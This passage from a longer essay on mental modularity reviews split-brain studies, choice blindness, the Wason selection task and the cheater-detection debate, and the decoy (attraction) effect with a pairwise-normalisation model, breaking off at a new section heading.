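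Volz and colleagues think cross-cueing could explain many of Pinto's results. Pinto's team replied that patients located objects about as quickly with the "wrong" hand as with the "right" one. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had many years to become fast at cross-cueing, and that Pinto's team hadn't reported response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative. Volz and colleagues also say that only the location of an object crossed over, while Pinto's team reported that patients also identified objects well above chance however they responded.

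Response times from other studies suggest that information crosses between the hemispheres by more than one route. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* pools five decades of studies in which people responded to a light as quickly as they could. After a complete cut, responses that had to cross between hemispheres took about 36 to 61 milliseconds longer, a bigger delay than in healthy people. That is probably too short for cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a movement and the other feels and interprets it, so a connection deep in the brain seems more likely. Cross-cueing is more plausible in a task where L.B. and another patient had to say which of two numbers had appeared, because they took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer for numbers on the left than for numbers on the right.

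### What a centimetre of fibres can do

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic split between the hemispheres in three new patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger and the blindfolded patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or on the other. Patient TJ was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand but 4 times out of 30 on the other, where guessing would give about 7 or 8. When she had an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

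Some of the other results are less decisive because Bekir and colleagues often had time for only a few trials. They counted a patient as disconnected if performance between the hemispheres wasn't significantly better than chance. The patient NR correctly named three of five objects in his left hand, but they classed this as a failure because someone with a one-in-five chance of guessing each object would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that no information crossed. These patients were also tested between six months and three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's had had much longer to adapt, so both sets of findings may be right.

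A fourth patient, BT, had surprising results. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum, which has around 250 million fibres, but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres intact at the back. Researchers expected his hemispheres to share visual information but not much else.

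BT showed no disconnection on any test. He located all ten touches on the opposite hand, named four of five objects in his left hand, and correctly judged nine times out of ten whether the numbers of fingers shown on the left and right sides of his view were the same. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in his two hemispheres was coordinated across widespread networks, unlike in patients with a complete cut. The deep connections were intact in all four patients, so they can't explain why only BT did so well.

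The researchers suspect that BT's brain had rerouted its connections in the six years after surgery. Nobody tested him soon after the operation, so they can't tell whether he recovered or was never disconnected. Either way, a small channel was apparently enough for one hemisphere to use what the other had received. That matters for Kurzban's argument, because the parts of an ordinary brain have far more connections between them than BT's hemispheres do. But the arrowhead illusion shows that the brain doesn't use every fact wherever it could help.

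### Do people with intact brains invent explanations?

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall studied this with a magic trick. In their best-known experiment, published with colleagues in Science in 2005, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but for 3 of the pairs used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

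People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include those they said afterwards they had suspected. In the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that their real choice lacked. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

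They later found the same effect with other kinds of choice. In a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. When they tried their choice again to explain it, they were given the other one. They noticed fewer than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, a trick reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Of 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

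So a person with an intact brain can sincerely explain a decision that never happened, much as the patient did with the shovel. But the patient's right hemisphere still had the information about the snow. Kurzban's account would need something similar in choice blindness, such as a part of the mind that still preferred the original face. In a later experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces, and a swap made them more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. If a hidden preference had persisted unchanged, we would expect the opposite. The original preferences were probably weak, and people worked out what they liked partly from what they seemed to have chosen.

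A unitary agent could do the same. If you pick a card and someone immediately hands you one, it is reasonable to assume that it is the one you picked, and outside psychology experiments it nearly always is.

Gazzaniga describes another sign that ordinary people over-explain things. A light appeared at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order, and people had to guess where it would appear next. They could have been right 80 per cent of the time by always guessing the top, but they looked for a pattern and got only 68 per cent. That is the expected score for someone who guesses the top 80 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere kept choosing the top, while the left hemisphere looked for a pattern, and patients could always offer a theory of it. The tendency behind the chicken-shed story therefore seems to exist without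 surgery, although a single reasoner with too much faith in patterns would be enough to produce it.

### From patients to ordinary minds

Split-brain cases are good evidence that one brain can hold two conflicting sets of information, each able to guide intelligent behaviour. The conflict appears because a surgeon has cut the corpus callosum, which normally prevents it by connecting the hemispheres. These cases therefore don't show that ordinary minds are divided.

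Kurzban could answer that an intact brain might have its own barriers, produced by evolution rather than surgery. That is possible, but evidence from split-brain patients can't show it. He would have to find the barriers one at a time, and the illusions provide only limited examples.

In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter compares testing a split-brain patient to emailing a company's customer service department without knowing whether the same person answers each time. If the replies take account of all your earlier messages together, you are probably dealing with one person. The patient who saw "key" and "ring" fails this test, because nothing she said or did combined the two words. This is a reason to credit her with two sets of beliefs during the trial, whether or not she has two streams of consciousness.

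Someone with an intact brain who sees the same two words will say "keyring", so the test that suggests there are two believers in the patient suggests there is one in everybody else. The patient would also say "keyring" if the words stayed on the screen long enough for her to move her eyes, because both hemispheres would then receive both words.

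## The four-card problem: reasoning that improves when the rule concerns cheating

People with intact brains can also look divided when they reason, because they often fail at a problem in one form and solve it easily in another. The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the claim that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

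The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could refute it, because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only 5 of the first 128 students to try the problem got it right. Most of the others chose either A and 4 or A alone.

In another version of the problem, a police officer in a bar is checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 18. The cards stand for four customers and show "beer", "cola", "24 years" and "16 years". Most people see that the officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. *Reason and less* puts the success rate at about 80 per cent for this rule and about 6 per cent for an arbitrary one like the rule about vowels.

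Both rules have the form "if P, then Q". Only a case of P without Q breaks such a rule, so the correct cards to turn over are those showing P and not-Q (a case where Q is false). A mind that applied one set of logical rules to everything should find the two problems equally easy. Fodor thought reasoning like this belonged to the central, non-modular part of the mind, so a module for some of it would count against his view too.

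### A mechanism for catching cheats

Leda Cosmides's explanation starts from the exchange of favours. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) quotes a !Kung woman, Nisa, who said she wouldn't share food with somebody who never gave her anything. Natural selection can favour this kind of cooperation only if people can recognise those who take help and give nothing back, because otherwise the cheats do better than the people who help them.

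Cosmides therefore proposed that people have a mechanism for reasoning about social contracts, rules of the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement". The mechanism looks for people who have taken the benefit and people who haven't met the requirement. In the bar, beer is the benefit and being over 18 is the requirement, so this search finds the right cards without requiring a general grasp of logic.

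The usual explanation in the 1980s was familiarity. People have come across under-age drinkers, so they know what a violation looks like. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) tested this with rules that no student could have met before, such as a law that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. In one story, a tribe prized cassava root and reserved it for men with tattoos. In another, the men with tattoos lived in a different place and perhaps ate what was available there. Of 24 Harvard students, 75 per cent chose the right cards when the rule rationed a benefit and 21 per cent when it described a coincidence. Only 46 per cent succeeded with an everyday rule about transport. A second experiment used private deals instead of tribal laws and gave similar results. These results are hard to explain by familiarity.

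### The switched rule

Mentioning a benefit might just have helped the students reason logically. To find out whether they were using logic or looking for cheats, Cosmides switched the halves of the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logic then requires checking the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava root. Neither can be a cheat, because one has met the requirement and the other hasn't taken the benefit. Someone looking for cheats should still check the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo.

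| Rule | Logically correct cards | Students who chose them | Cards of possible cheats | Students who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If he eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo | Eats cassava root; no tattoo | 75% | Eats cassava root; no tattoo | 75% |
| If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava root | Has a tattoo; doesn't eat cassava root | 4% | Eats cassava root; no tattoo | 67% |

With switched private deals, 75 per cent chose the possible cheats and nobody chose the logically correct cards.

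So the story about a benefit didn't make people better at formal logic, but that doesn't show they used a mechanism for catching cheats. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, point out that people often take "if" to work in both directions. Saying "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10" also implies that you won't get the money unless you hand over the watch. Understood that way, the rule forbids taking the money and keeping the watch, so the cards that could reveal a cheat are the correct ones to turn over.

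This seems to explain the private deals well, and it extends fairly naturally to the cassava root rule. In the story, cassava root is only for men with tattoos, so readers know what the law is for even if its wording is reversed. The switched rule shows that people respond to what they think a rule means, not to the order of its clauses. A general ability to understand what speakers mean would produce the same result.

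### Rules about what people must do

Several rivals to Cosmides's theory attribute the improvement to deontic rules, a much wider class that covers any rule about what people must or may do. The drinking-age rule is deontic, while the vowel rule is a description that could be false.

Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, argued that the two kinds of rule differ in structure as well as content. A 16-year-old with a beer doesn't make the drinking-age rule false. The officer takes that rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas someone doing the vowel version has to find out whether a claim is true. On Fodor's analysis, a deontic rule makes Q (here, being old enough to drink) a requirement. That would help to explain why people remember to check the 16-year-old but usually overlook the equivalent card in the vowel version. If Fodor is right, people answer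 the two versions differently because one reasoner is being asked different questions.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for reasoning about permission, in which anyone who takes an action must first satisfy a precondition. They tested a rule of that form that mentioned no benefits or particular action, and 61 per cent of people chose the right cards, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the comparison was unfair, because everyone has experience of preconditions and hardly anyone has experience of rules about the backs of cards. Cheng and Holyoak had also restated the permission rule in other words, which might have made it easier to understand.

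In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) made a fairer comparison by using only deontic rules. Students read that the elders of an island tribe had made a law requiring people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. When the law applied to anyone going out at night, 20 of 25 students chose the right cards. When it applied to staying home at night, 13 of 25 did, and when it applied to taking out the garbage, 11 of 25 did. Going out is a treat for most students, but staying in and taking out the garbage are not. If permission were all that mattered, the three laws should have been equally easy.

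An experiment set in a department store had a similar outcome. When employees had to check that a manager had approved any sale over $30, 72 per cent of people chose correctly, compared with 48 per cent when the rule concerned signatures on blue inventory forms and 32 per cent when it concerned where to file the forms.

These results are good evidence that a deontic rule isn't enough to make the problem easy, but deontic form may still make some difference. Success on the dull laws about staying in and garbage was 44 to 52 per cent, well above the 5 to 30 per cent that Cosmides and colleagues give as typical for descriptive rules. The groups were also small, and the difference between 72 and 48 per cent was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

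### Cheats, saboteurs and absent-minded volunteers

Cosmides and colleagues then kept the rule the same and changed the people who might break it. The rule is that a student assigned to Dover High must live in Dover City, whose high taxes pay for the school. Dover High is good, and the neighbouring Hanover High is mediocre. Participants supervised four volunteers who sorted the students' documents, and had to say which documents they needed to check for violations.

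When the volunteers were mothers who had processed their own children's papers and might have cheated, 68 per cent of participants chose correctly. When the volunteers were absent-minded elderly ladies who might have made mistakes, 27 per cent did. A third group read that the volunteers wanted to cause chaos because the participant had fired their friend, and 45 per cent of that group chose correctly.

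A larger experiment with a similar rule separately varied whether the volunteers stood to benefit, whether they intended to break the rule, and whether they could easily do so. Some versions made cheating difficult by using code numbers to hide which child each document belonged to. The success rate was 64 per cent with all three factors present, 46 per cent with two, and 26 per cent with one or none. Since each factor mattered separately, Cosmides and colleagues concluded that the mechanism detects people disposed to cheat, not simply broken rules. This makes sense if its purpose is to help people choose whom to trust, because an honest mistake reveals little about how somebody will behave next time.

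The prediction is surprising, and theories that appeal only to the wording of the rule can't explain the result. Theories that appeal to gains and losses also have trouble explaining it. Taxpayers lose as much when a child gets into Dover High by accident as when the child's mother cheats, so if people were checking for losses, they should have done equally well in both cases.

There may be a simpler explanation, though. A mother who cheats will misassign children in only one direction, by sending a child who doesn't live in Dover City to the better school. An absent-minded volunteer might just as easily send a Dover City child to Hanover High, and a saboteur could do so too. That wouldn't break the rule as written, but a conscientious supervisor might check for it, and the experimenters counted any extra card as a wrong answer. The same explanation would account for why people do well on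 precaution rules, such as "if you work with toxic gases, you must wear a gas mask," even when violations are accidental. Forgetting the mask is dangerous, while wearing one unnecessarily is not, so only one kind of mistake is worth looking for. We could test the explanation by checking whether people looking for mistakes failed mainly by turning over too many cards.

### Do people just choose the cards that seem relevant?

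Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the task hardly measures reasoning. On their account, people choose the cards that seem relevant while they are still working out what the problem means. With the vowel rule, those are the cards the rule mentions. With the drinking rule, people think of the case the rule forbids, so they choose beer and 16.

They concluded that any rule can be made easy to test if people can easily imagine P without Q and have a reason to care about it. In one of their problems, the prince of a country with no unemployment benefits boasts that everybody of working age there has a job. People can easily picture an exception because there is an ordinary word for it, "unemployed", and the boast makes exceptions interesting. In this version, 70 per cent of participants chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that people over 65 don't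 have jobs, only 25 per cent did. Both rules are descriptive and neither involves an exchange or cheating, so the improvement can occur without a mechanism for social contracts.

Girotto and colleagues also got people to do worse with a deontic rule. They asked participants to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed a rule that anyone travelling to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When participants read that the rule had lapsed and some clients might have followed it by mistake, 15 per cent did. Most of the others chose the clients who were going to East Africa and the clients who had been immunised. Cosmides's theory explains why people stopped looking for violations, since ignoring a rule that has lapsed isn't cheating. Only the relevance account also explains why they looked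 for clients who had been immunised unnecessarily, since those clients may complain.

Sperber and Girotto had a more basic objection to some of the earlier experiments, in which the instructions had told people to look for cheats. If people look for cheats because they were told to, this isn't evidence of a special mechanism. Sperber and Girotto asked two groups of 30 Italian students about a deal in which tourists give islanders tomato sauce in return for bracelets. One group had to check only whether everyone had respected the rule. None of them chose the pair of cards that could reveal a cheat, and most chose the pair that could reveal a completed exchange. The other group also had to check whether any tourists had been cheated, and 57 per cent chose the pair that could reveal a cheat.

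They then made cheating easier, by having the tourists promise to send a photograph from Italy after they got the bracelet. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, only 17 per cent chose the cards that would reveal cheats. But when a company advertised a cure for insomnia by post, 44 per cent chose those cards without any such hint. So a social contract doesn't automatically trigger a search for cheats, contrary to what the simplest version of Cosmides's theory implies. The 2010 version, in which the search depends on signs that someone may intend to cheat, fits these results better. Even so, one might have expected people to be more suspicious of the tourists who promised photographs.

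The objection about instructions doesn't apply to the law about red rocks, because the experimenters asked only whether anyone had broken it. Relevance theorists therefore have to explain why people find it more relevant that someone went out without a rock than that someone stayed in without one. They might say that a law about going out sounds like a restriction with a purpose, while a law about staying in just sounds odd. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they could measure relevance before seeing which cards people choose.

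### Choosing the most informative cards

Choosing the 4 in Wason's original problem may be more reasonable than it looks. In *Optimal data selection* (1994), Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested that people treat the task as a scientist would, by looking for the most informative test of a hypothesis, and argued that the most common choices are then rational.

Suppose we want to know whether a rare trait P always brings a rare trait Q, when 10 per cent of people have P and 20 per cent have Q. If the rule is true, everyone with P also has Q, so half of the people with Q have P. If the traits are unrelated, only 10 per cent of the people with Q have P. Checking whether someone with Q has P is therefore useful. Checking someone without Q is less useful, because the chance that they lack P is 100 per cent if the rule is true and still 90 per cent if the traits are unrelated.

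We can measure how much each card should reduce our uncertainty in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the rule is as likely to be true as not, the expected gains are

P: 0.61, Q: 0.15, not-Q: 0.05, not-P: 0.01.

When most traits are rare, as they are in the world, the best two cards for testing a claim are P and Q, the same pair that people most often choose wrongly in Wason's problem. On this account, people apply a habit that works well for claims about the world to a puzzle about four cards. An officer in a bar is trying to catch people who break a rule, and the best cards for that are P and not-Q. A single reasoner who always chose the cards that best served the purpose would then produce both results. However, this doesn't explain why intention mattered so much at Dover High, where participants always had to find violations of the same rule.

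Psychologists still disagree about which theory best explains the task. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes an analysis of 228 experiments by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Phil Johnson-Laird, who argued that it eliminated almost all of the later theories. The three favour a general two-process theory, in which intuition leads people to cases that match the rule and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples. According to *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask*, critics replied that their model often failed to fit the data and that the field was still far from narrowing down the theories.

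### The patient R.M.

Brain damage provides another kind of evidence, since it might impair reasoning about cheats and leave other reasoning intact. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, studied a man known as R.M. A bicycle accident in 1974, when he was 25, had damaged the lower front of his brain on both sides and cut off the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, from its main source of input. He attempted selection tasks with 18 social contracts and 23 precaution rules. The researchers had matched the two sets for length and for how difficult 37 healthy people found them.

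| | Precaution rules | Social contracts |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% | 39% |
| Healthy people (average) | 71% | 70% |
| Patient R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |

R.B. and B.G. had damage that overlapped with R.M.'s, so brain injury in general doesn't explain his difficulty. Among healthy people, the gap between the two scores averaged 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11.5. R.M.'s gap of 31 points was about 2.6 standard deviations above that average.

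This counts against theories in which one general scheme handles both kinds of rule, including Cheng and Holyoak's. A single dissociation can arise because one task is harder than the other, but that is less of a worry here than in most cases. Healthy people found the two sets equally hard, and R.M. didn't especially miss the problems that other people got wrong. But Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a patient with the reverse pattern would make the case much stronger, and the evidence comes from one man who took a few dozen problems.

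His impairment may also extend beyond cheat detection. R.M. had trouble recognising when someone in a story had said something tactless, and he did worse than the other patients at picking out words for mental states. Someone who struggles to understand what other people want and intend will probably struggle to identify cheats, but can still see that people who handle toxic chemicals need masks. In a brain-imaging study in Italy, rules about social exchange activated a network on the right side of the brain that descriptive rules didn't, even when the descriptive rules were about people. Discover's *Cheating on the Brain* notes that this network might also handle social problems other than exchange.

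### Evidence from other cultures

Cosmides and colleagues report that people in every culture tested so far do well on social contract problems, including the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and mostly don't read. In Britain and Nepal, children aged three and four can already identify people who break the terms of an exchange. *Can followers detect political leaders who cheat?* (2025) reports eight selection-task experiments in China. Participants were good at detecting leaders who cheated but not at detecting leaders' ideology, as political scientist Troels Bøggild had found in democracies.

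The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on Western schooling or life in a market economy. But this evidence doesn't favour Cosmides over her rivals. People everywhere have rules about what is allowed and have to work out what a speaker means, so a general scheme for permission or a sense of relevance would also appear in every culture.

### What a cheat detector would be like

Even if Cosmides is right that natural selection shaped a specialised mechanism for catching cheats, that mechanism needn't be encapsulated, and the experiments suggest that it isn't. Whether people look for cheats depends on who stands to gain, what the volunteers intend and whether code numbers make cheating difficult. Sperber and Girotto compare people with vampire bats, which share blood with one another. A bat can apparently detect a cheat by noticing that another bat has a swollen stomach but won't regurgitate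 any blood. A mechanism that relies on such a simple cue could ignore nearly everything else the bat knows. Human deals have no such common sign, so a person has to understand the deal to identify the cheat, and almost any knowledge might help.

The selection task also supports Kurzban's view less than the illusions do. A student who catches the under-age drinker but turns over the 4 has solved one problem and made a mistake on another, without holding two contradictory beliefs. In the same way, someone might add up prices quickly but be slow at the same sums in a textbook. The task would support isolated modules only if people couldn't use the skill on abstract problems even when they had a reason to.

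Some evidence suggests that people can apply this reasoning to a rule stated without its purpose. In one of Cheng and Holyoak's experiments, people could move back and forth between a rule with a story that explained its purpose and a rule without one, and more than half solved the bare version. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people the same bare rule about postage without the explained one, they found no improvement over abstract rules. Cosmides criticised the design of Cheng and Holyoak's experiment, suggesting that people had carried the answer over from one problem to the other, which Cox and Griggs had already shown can happen.

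## The attraction effect: a third option that changes the choice between two others

In the selection task, the story around the rule changes, so a single reasoner may have good reasons to answer differently. That explanation is harder to defend for some choice experiments, in which the experimenter keeps the original options and adds one that almost nobody wants.

Suppose a shop sells two brands of beer. One costs $1.80 for a six-pack and scores 50 out of 100 for quality, and the other costs $2.60 and scores 70. Some people prefer the cheaper beer and some the better one. The shop then adds a third brand that costs $2.20 and scores 40. The $1.80 brand dominates the new one, meaning it is better in every respect, but the $2.60 brand doesn't, because the new one is cheaper.

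Researchers call the new brand the decoy, the brand that dominates it the target, and the remaining brand the competitor. The attraction effect is the finding that adding a decoy often increases the share of people who choose the target. The decoy shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, since nobody has a reason to buy it.

### The regularity condition

The effect breaks a rule called regularity. If *S* is a set of options, *T* is a larger set that contains all of *S*, and *x* is an option in *S*, then

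P(*x* chosen from *S*) ≥ P(*x* chosen from *T*).

According to the principle of regularity, adding a new option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing one but can't increase it. The psychologist Duncan Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

Regularity matters here because chance alone can't explain a violation of it. Suppose the value somebody puts on each beer varies from moment to moment, and they buy whichever they value most at the time. Whenever they choose the $1.80 beer over two rivals, they would also have chosen it over the $2.60 beer alone. So adding a decoy can't make them choose the $1.80 beer more often, however much the values vary, unless the decoy itself changes those values.

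A sensible person can still break the rule. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, borrow the example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds an even more expensive dish, the diner may order the one that used to be the most expensive. This diner has one stable preference, which depends on the menu as well as the dish. The beer experiment is more puzzling because people don't seem to need a rule like the diner's to choose a beer.

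### What Huber, Payne and Puto found

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two numbers. Adding a decoy as a third option raised the share of the option it was meant to favour by an average of 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. The favoured option gained share in 18 of 24 comparisons, violating regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. Students chose the decoy itself only about 2 per cent of the time.

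The effect looks weaker within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with a decoy and 53 per cent without. Excluding the few cases in which students chose the decoy, they changed their minds in 109 of 541. In 69 of these they picked the target with the decoy and the competitor without it, and in 40 they did the opposite. Chance should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other, so it probably explains about 80 of the 109, or 40 in each direction. The decoy could explain the other 29, about 5 per cent of the choices. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

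### Similarity and compromise

Before 1982, researchers expected a new product to hurt the products it most resembled. Suppose buyers divide evenly between a cheap car and a luxury car, and a second, equally good luxury car comes on sale. Half would probably still buy the cheap car, and the two luxury cars would share the rest. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this similarity effect in 1972. If the new car took customers from both in proportion, each car would end up with a third of the buyers. The similarity effect breaks that assumption of proportional losses but not regularity, because neither original car gains customers. The decoy instead helps the option it most resembles.

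The compromise effect occurs when an option becomes more popular because a new one makes it the middle choice. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-priced one and the rest split between the other two, so the mid-priced camera was about twice as popular as the cheap one.

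Any good theory has to explain why adding a similar option makes people less likely to choose the original when the two are equally good, but more likely to choose it when the new one is clearly worse.

### Two selves or one?

A modular theorist could say that the beer drinker has one system that looks for bargains and another that looks for quality, and that the decoy is a cue that favours the bargain-seeking one. The economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz proposed a more exact theory in 2012, in which two selves inside one person bargain with each other.

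We can apply their idea to the beers with a simple bargaining rule. One self cares only about price and ranks the target first, the decoy second and the competitor third. The other cares only about quality and ranks the competitor first, the target second and the decoy third. Suppose they settle on the option whose worse ranking is the least bad. The target wins because its worse ranking is second, while the other two each come last with one of the selves. Without the decoy, the target and the competitor tie. The rule also produces the compromise effect, because a middle option comes second in both rankings and each extreme option comes last in one.

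If the selves added their rankings instead of bargaining, the target would still beat the competitor, with a total of 3 against 4 (lower is better). But a middle option (2 + 2) would tie with the two extremes (1 + 3 each). *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows more generally that adding ranks can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

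The theory of two selves explains the attraction effect, but a theory of one person who dislikes choosing anything that comes last on price or quality predicts the same choices. The two selves also know the same facts and disagree only about what matters, so they aren't isolated in the way Kurzban's argument requires.

Another proposal, from Simonson, is that people choose what they can most easily justify, and being better than another option in every way is a good justification. This sounds more like Kurzban's press secretary, the system that explains a person's conduct. A modular theorist could say that this system also influences conduct, although it is supposed to explain decisions without making them. A unitary agent who expects to have to give reasons could behave in the same way.

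### One calculation that produces the effect

A unitary theorist can treat the set of options as one of the things that a single process takes into account. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, give an unusually simple account of how this could work. Their model compares each option with each rival on one attribute at a time. If the option has *x* of the attribute and the rival has *y*, the option scores

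*x* / (*x* + *y*).

The option's value is the sum of these scores over all its rivals and all the attributes. Dividing like this is called normalisation. Neuroscientists first used it to model vision, and it seems to occur in decisions too, since the brain activity that encodes one option's value falls when another option's value rises. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a brain that encoded absolute amounts would have trouble telling one dollar from two if it also had to tell one million dollars from two million.

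Let option A have 80 units of one attribute and 20 of the other, and let B have 20 and 80. Between the two of them, A scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and so does B. Now add a decoy D with 70 and 10, which A dominates and B doesn't. The totals become

A: 1 + 80/150 + 20/30 = 2.20,

B: 1 + 20/90 + 80/90 = 2.11,

and D gets 1.69. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. B has eight times as much of the second attribute as D, but no single comparison can earn more than 1, so this advantage earns B only 0.89, while A gets 0.67 for having twice as much as D. On the first attribute, A gets 0.53 and B only 0.22.

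The same formula gives the compromise effect. If the third option has 90 and 10, A becomes the middle option and beats B by 2.14 to 2.07.

Huber and colleagues tested four kinds of decoy, so we can compare their results with the lead the formula gives A over B for similar decoys.

| Decoy | Amounts | A's lead over B in the model | Target's average gain in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than A on A's weak attribute | 80 and 10 | 0.08 | 13 points |
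| Much worse than A on A's weak attribute | 80 and 5 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Worse than A on both | 70 and 10 | 0.09 | 8 points |
| Worse than A on A's strong attribute | 70 and 20 | 0.01 | 4 points |

The model correctly predicts which decoy is least effective. It also predicts that the much worse decoy will help A about twice as much as the moderately worse one, but Huber and colleagues found no difference. However, the model's amounts are meant to represent how much people value an attribute, and a beer with a score of 30 may not seem much worse than one with 40.

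Landry and Webb also predict that people should prefer B if they can see, but can't choose, an option that resembles A and is better than both A and B. If that option has values of 90 and 30, for example, A scores 1.87 and B scores 1.91. Data from an experiment with gambles by Alireza Soltani and colleagues fit this prediction, but experiments on unavailable options have given conflicting results.

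In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb found that pairwise normalisation fitted two sets of choices better than the standard model, in which each option has a fixed value plus some chance variation. It also better predicted choices that they hadn't used to fit it. Landry and Webb don't derive the similarity effect, but chance variation can produce it.

A person who followed this formula would have one store of information and one procedure, and would use every fact about every option, but would have no fixed ranking of options. Suppose option A has 3, 2 and 1 units of three attributes, B has 2, 1 and 3, and C has 1, 3 and 2. In pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 1.52 to 1.48. People sometimes choose in circles like this. In a 1954 experiment by Kenneth May, 17 of 62 students did so when choosing between imaginary spouses, all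 in the same direction. The formula therefore describes a single agent only if we allow that agent's preferences to depend on what else is on offer, as Fodor did in his example of coffee and tea.

### Slime moulds, ants and rectangles

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no brain. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it a choice between food that was 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and food that was 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light, which harms it. As Yong describes in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third option, 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, about 80 per cent of the moulds chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent food.

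Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that comparing options, instead of valuing each one separately, is not a side effect of having neurons. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, explains how a slime mould, a single cell with no neurons, can decide at all. The cell is made of many tiny units that expand and contract rhythmically. They speed up near food and stiffen near light, and each affects the rhythm of its neighbours, so the fluid inside the cell flows towards the better places.

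The slime mould's units all do the same job, and a piece cut from the cell becomes a complete slime mould within minutes. Someone sympathetic to Kurzban might still call these units a committee, but they are not specialised modules. So an organism can respond to a decoy without such modules, and without anything in it that holds beliefs or needs to justify itself.

Studies of ants make it even harder to infer from inconsistent choices that a mind contains several agents. Beekman and Latty list individual ants among the animals that a decoy can sway. But *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new nest are immune to decoys in some situations. So a collection of separate agents can choose more consistently than one of its members.

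People also show these effects in tasks that don't involve preferences. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, showed students three black rectangles and asked which had the largest area. Two were equal in area, one tall and one wide, and the third was a slightly smaller version of one of them. With the most effective kind of decoy, 69 per cent of the students showed an attraction effect. In similar experiments with other students, 69 per cent showed a similarity effect and 66 per cent a compromise effect, though the evidence for the compromise effect was borderline (*p* = 0.054). Rival systems for price and quality are unlikely to explain the result, because the task had no bargain to find and the students received no feedback on their answers.

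These results show that the attraction effect alone is no reason to think that a mind contains several choosers, though they don't prove that the same mechanism causes it in slime moulds, in people judging rectangles and in people choosing beers.

### When the decoy is informative

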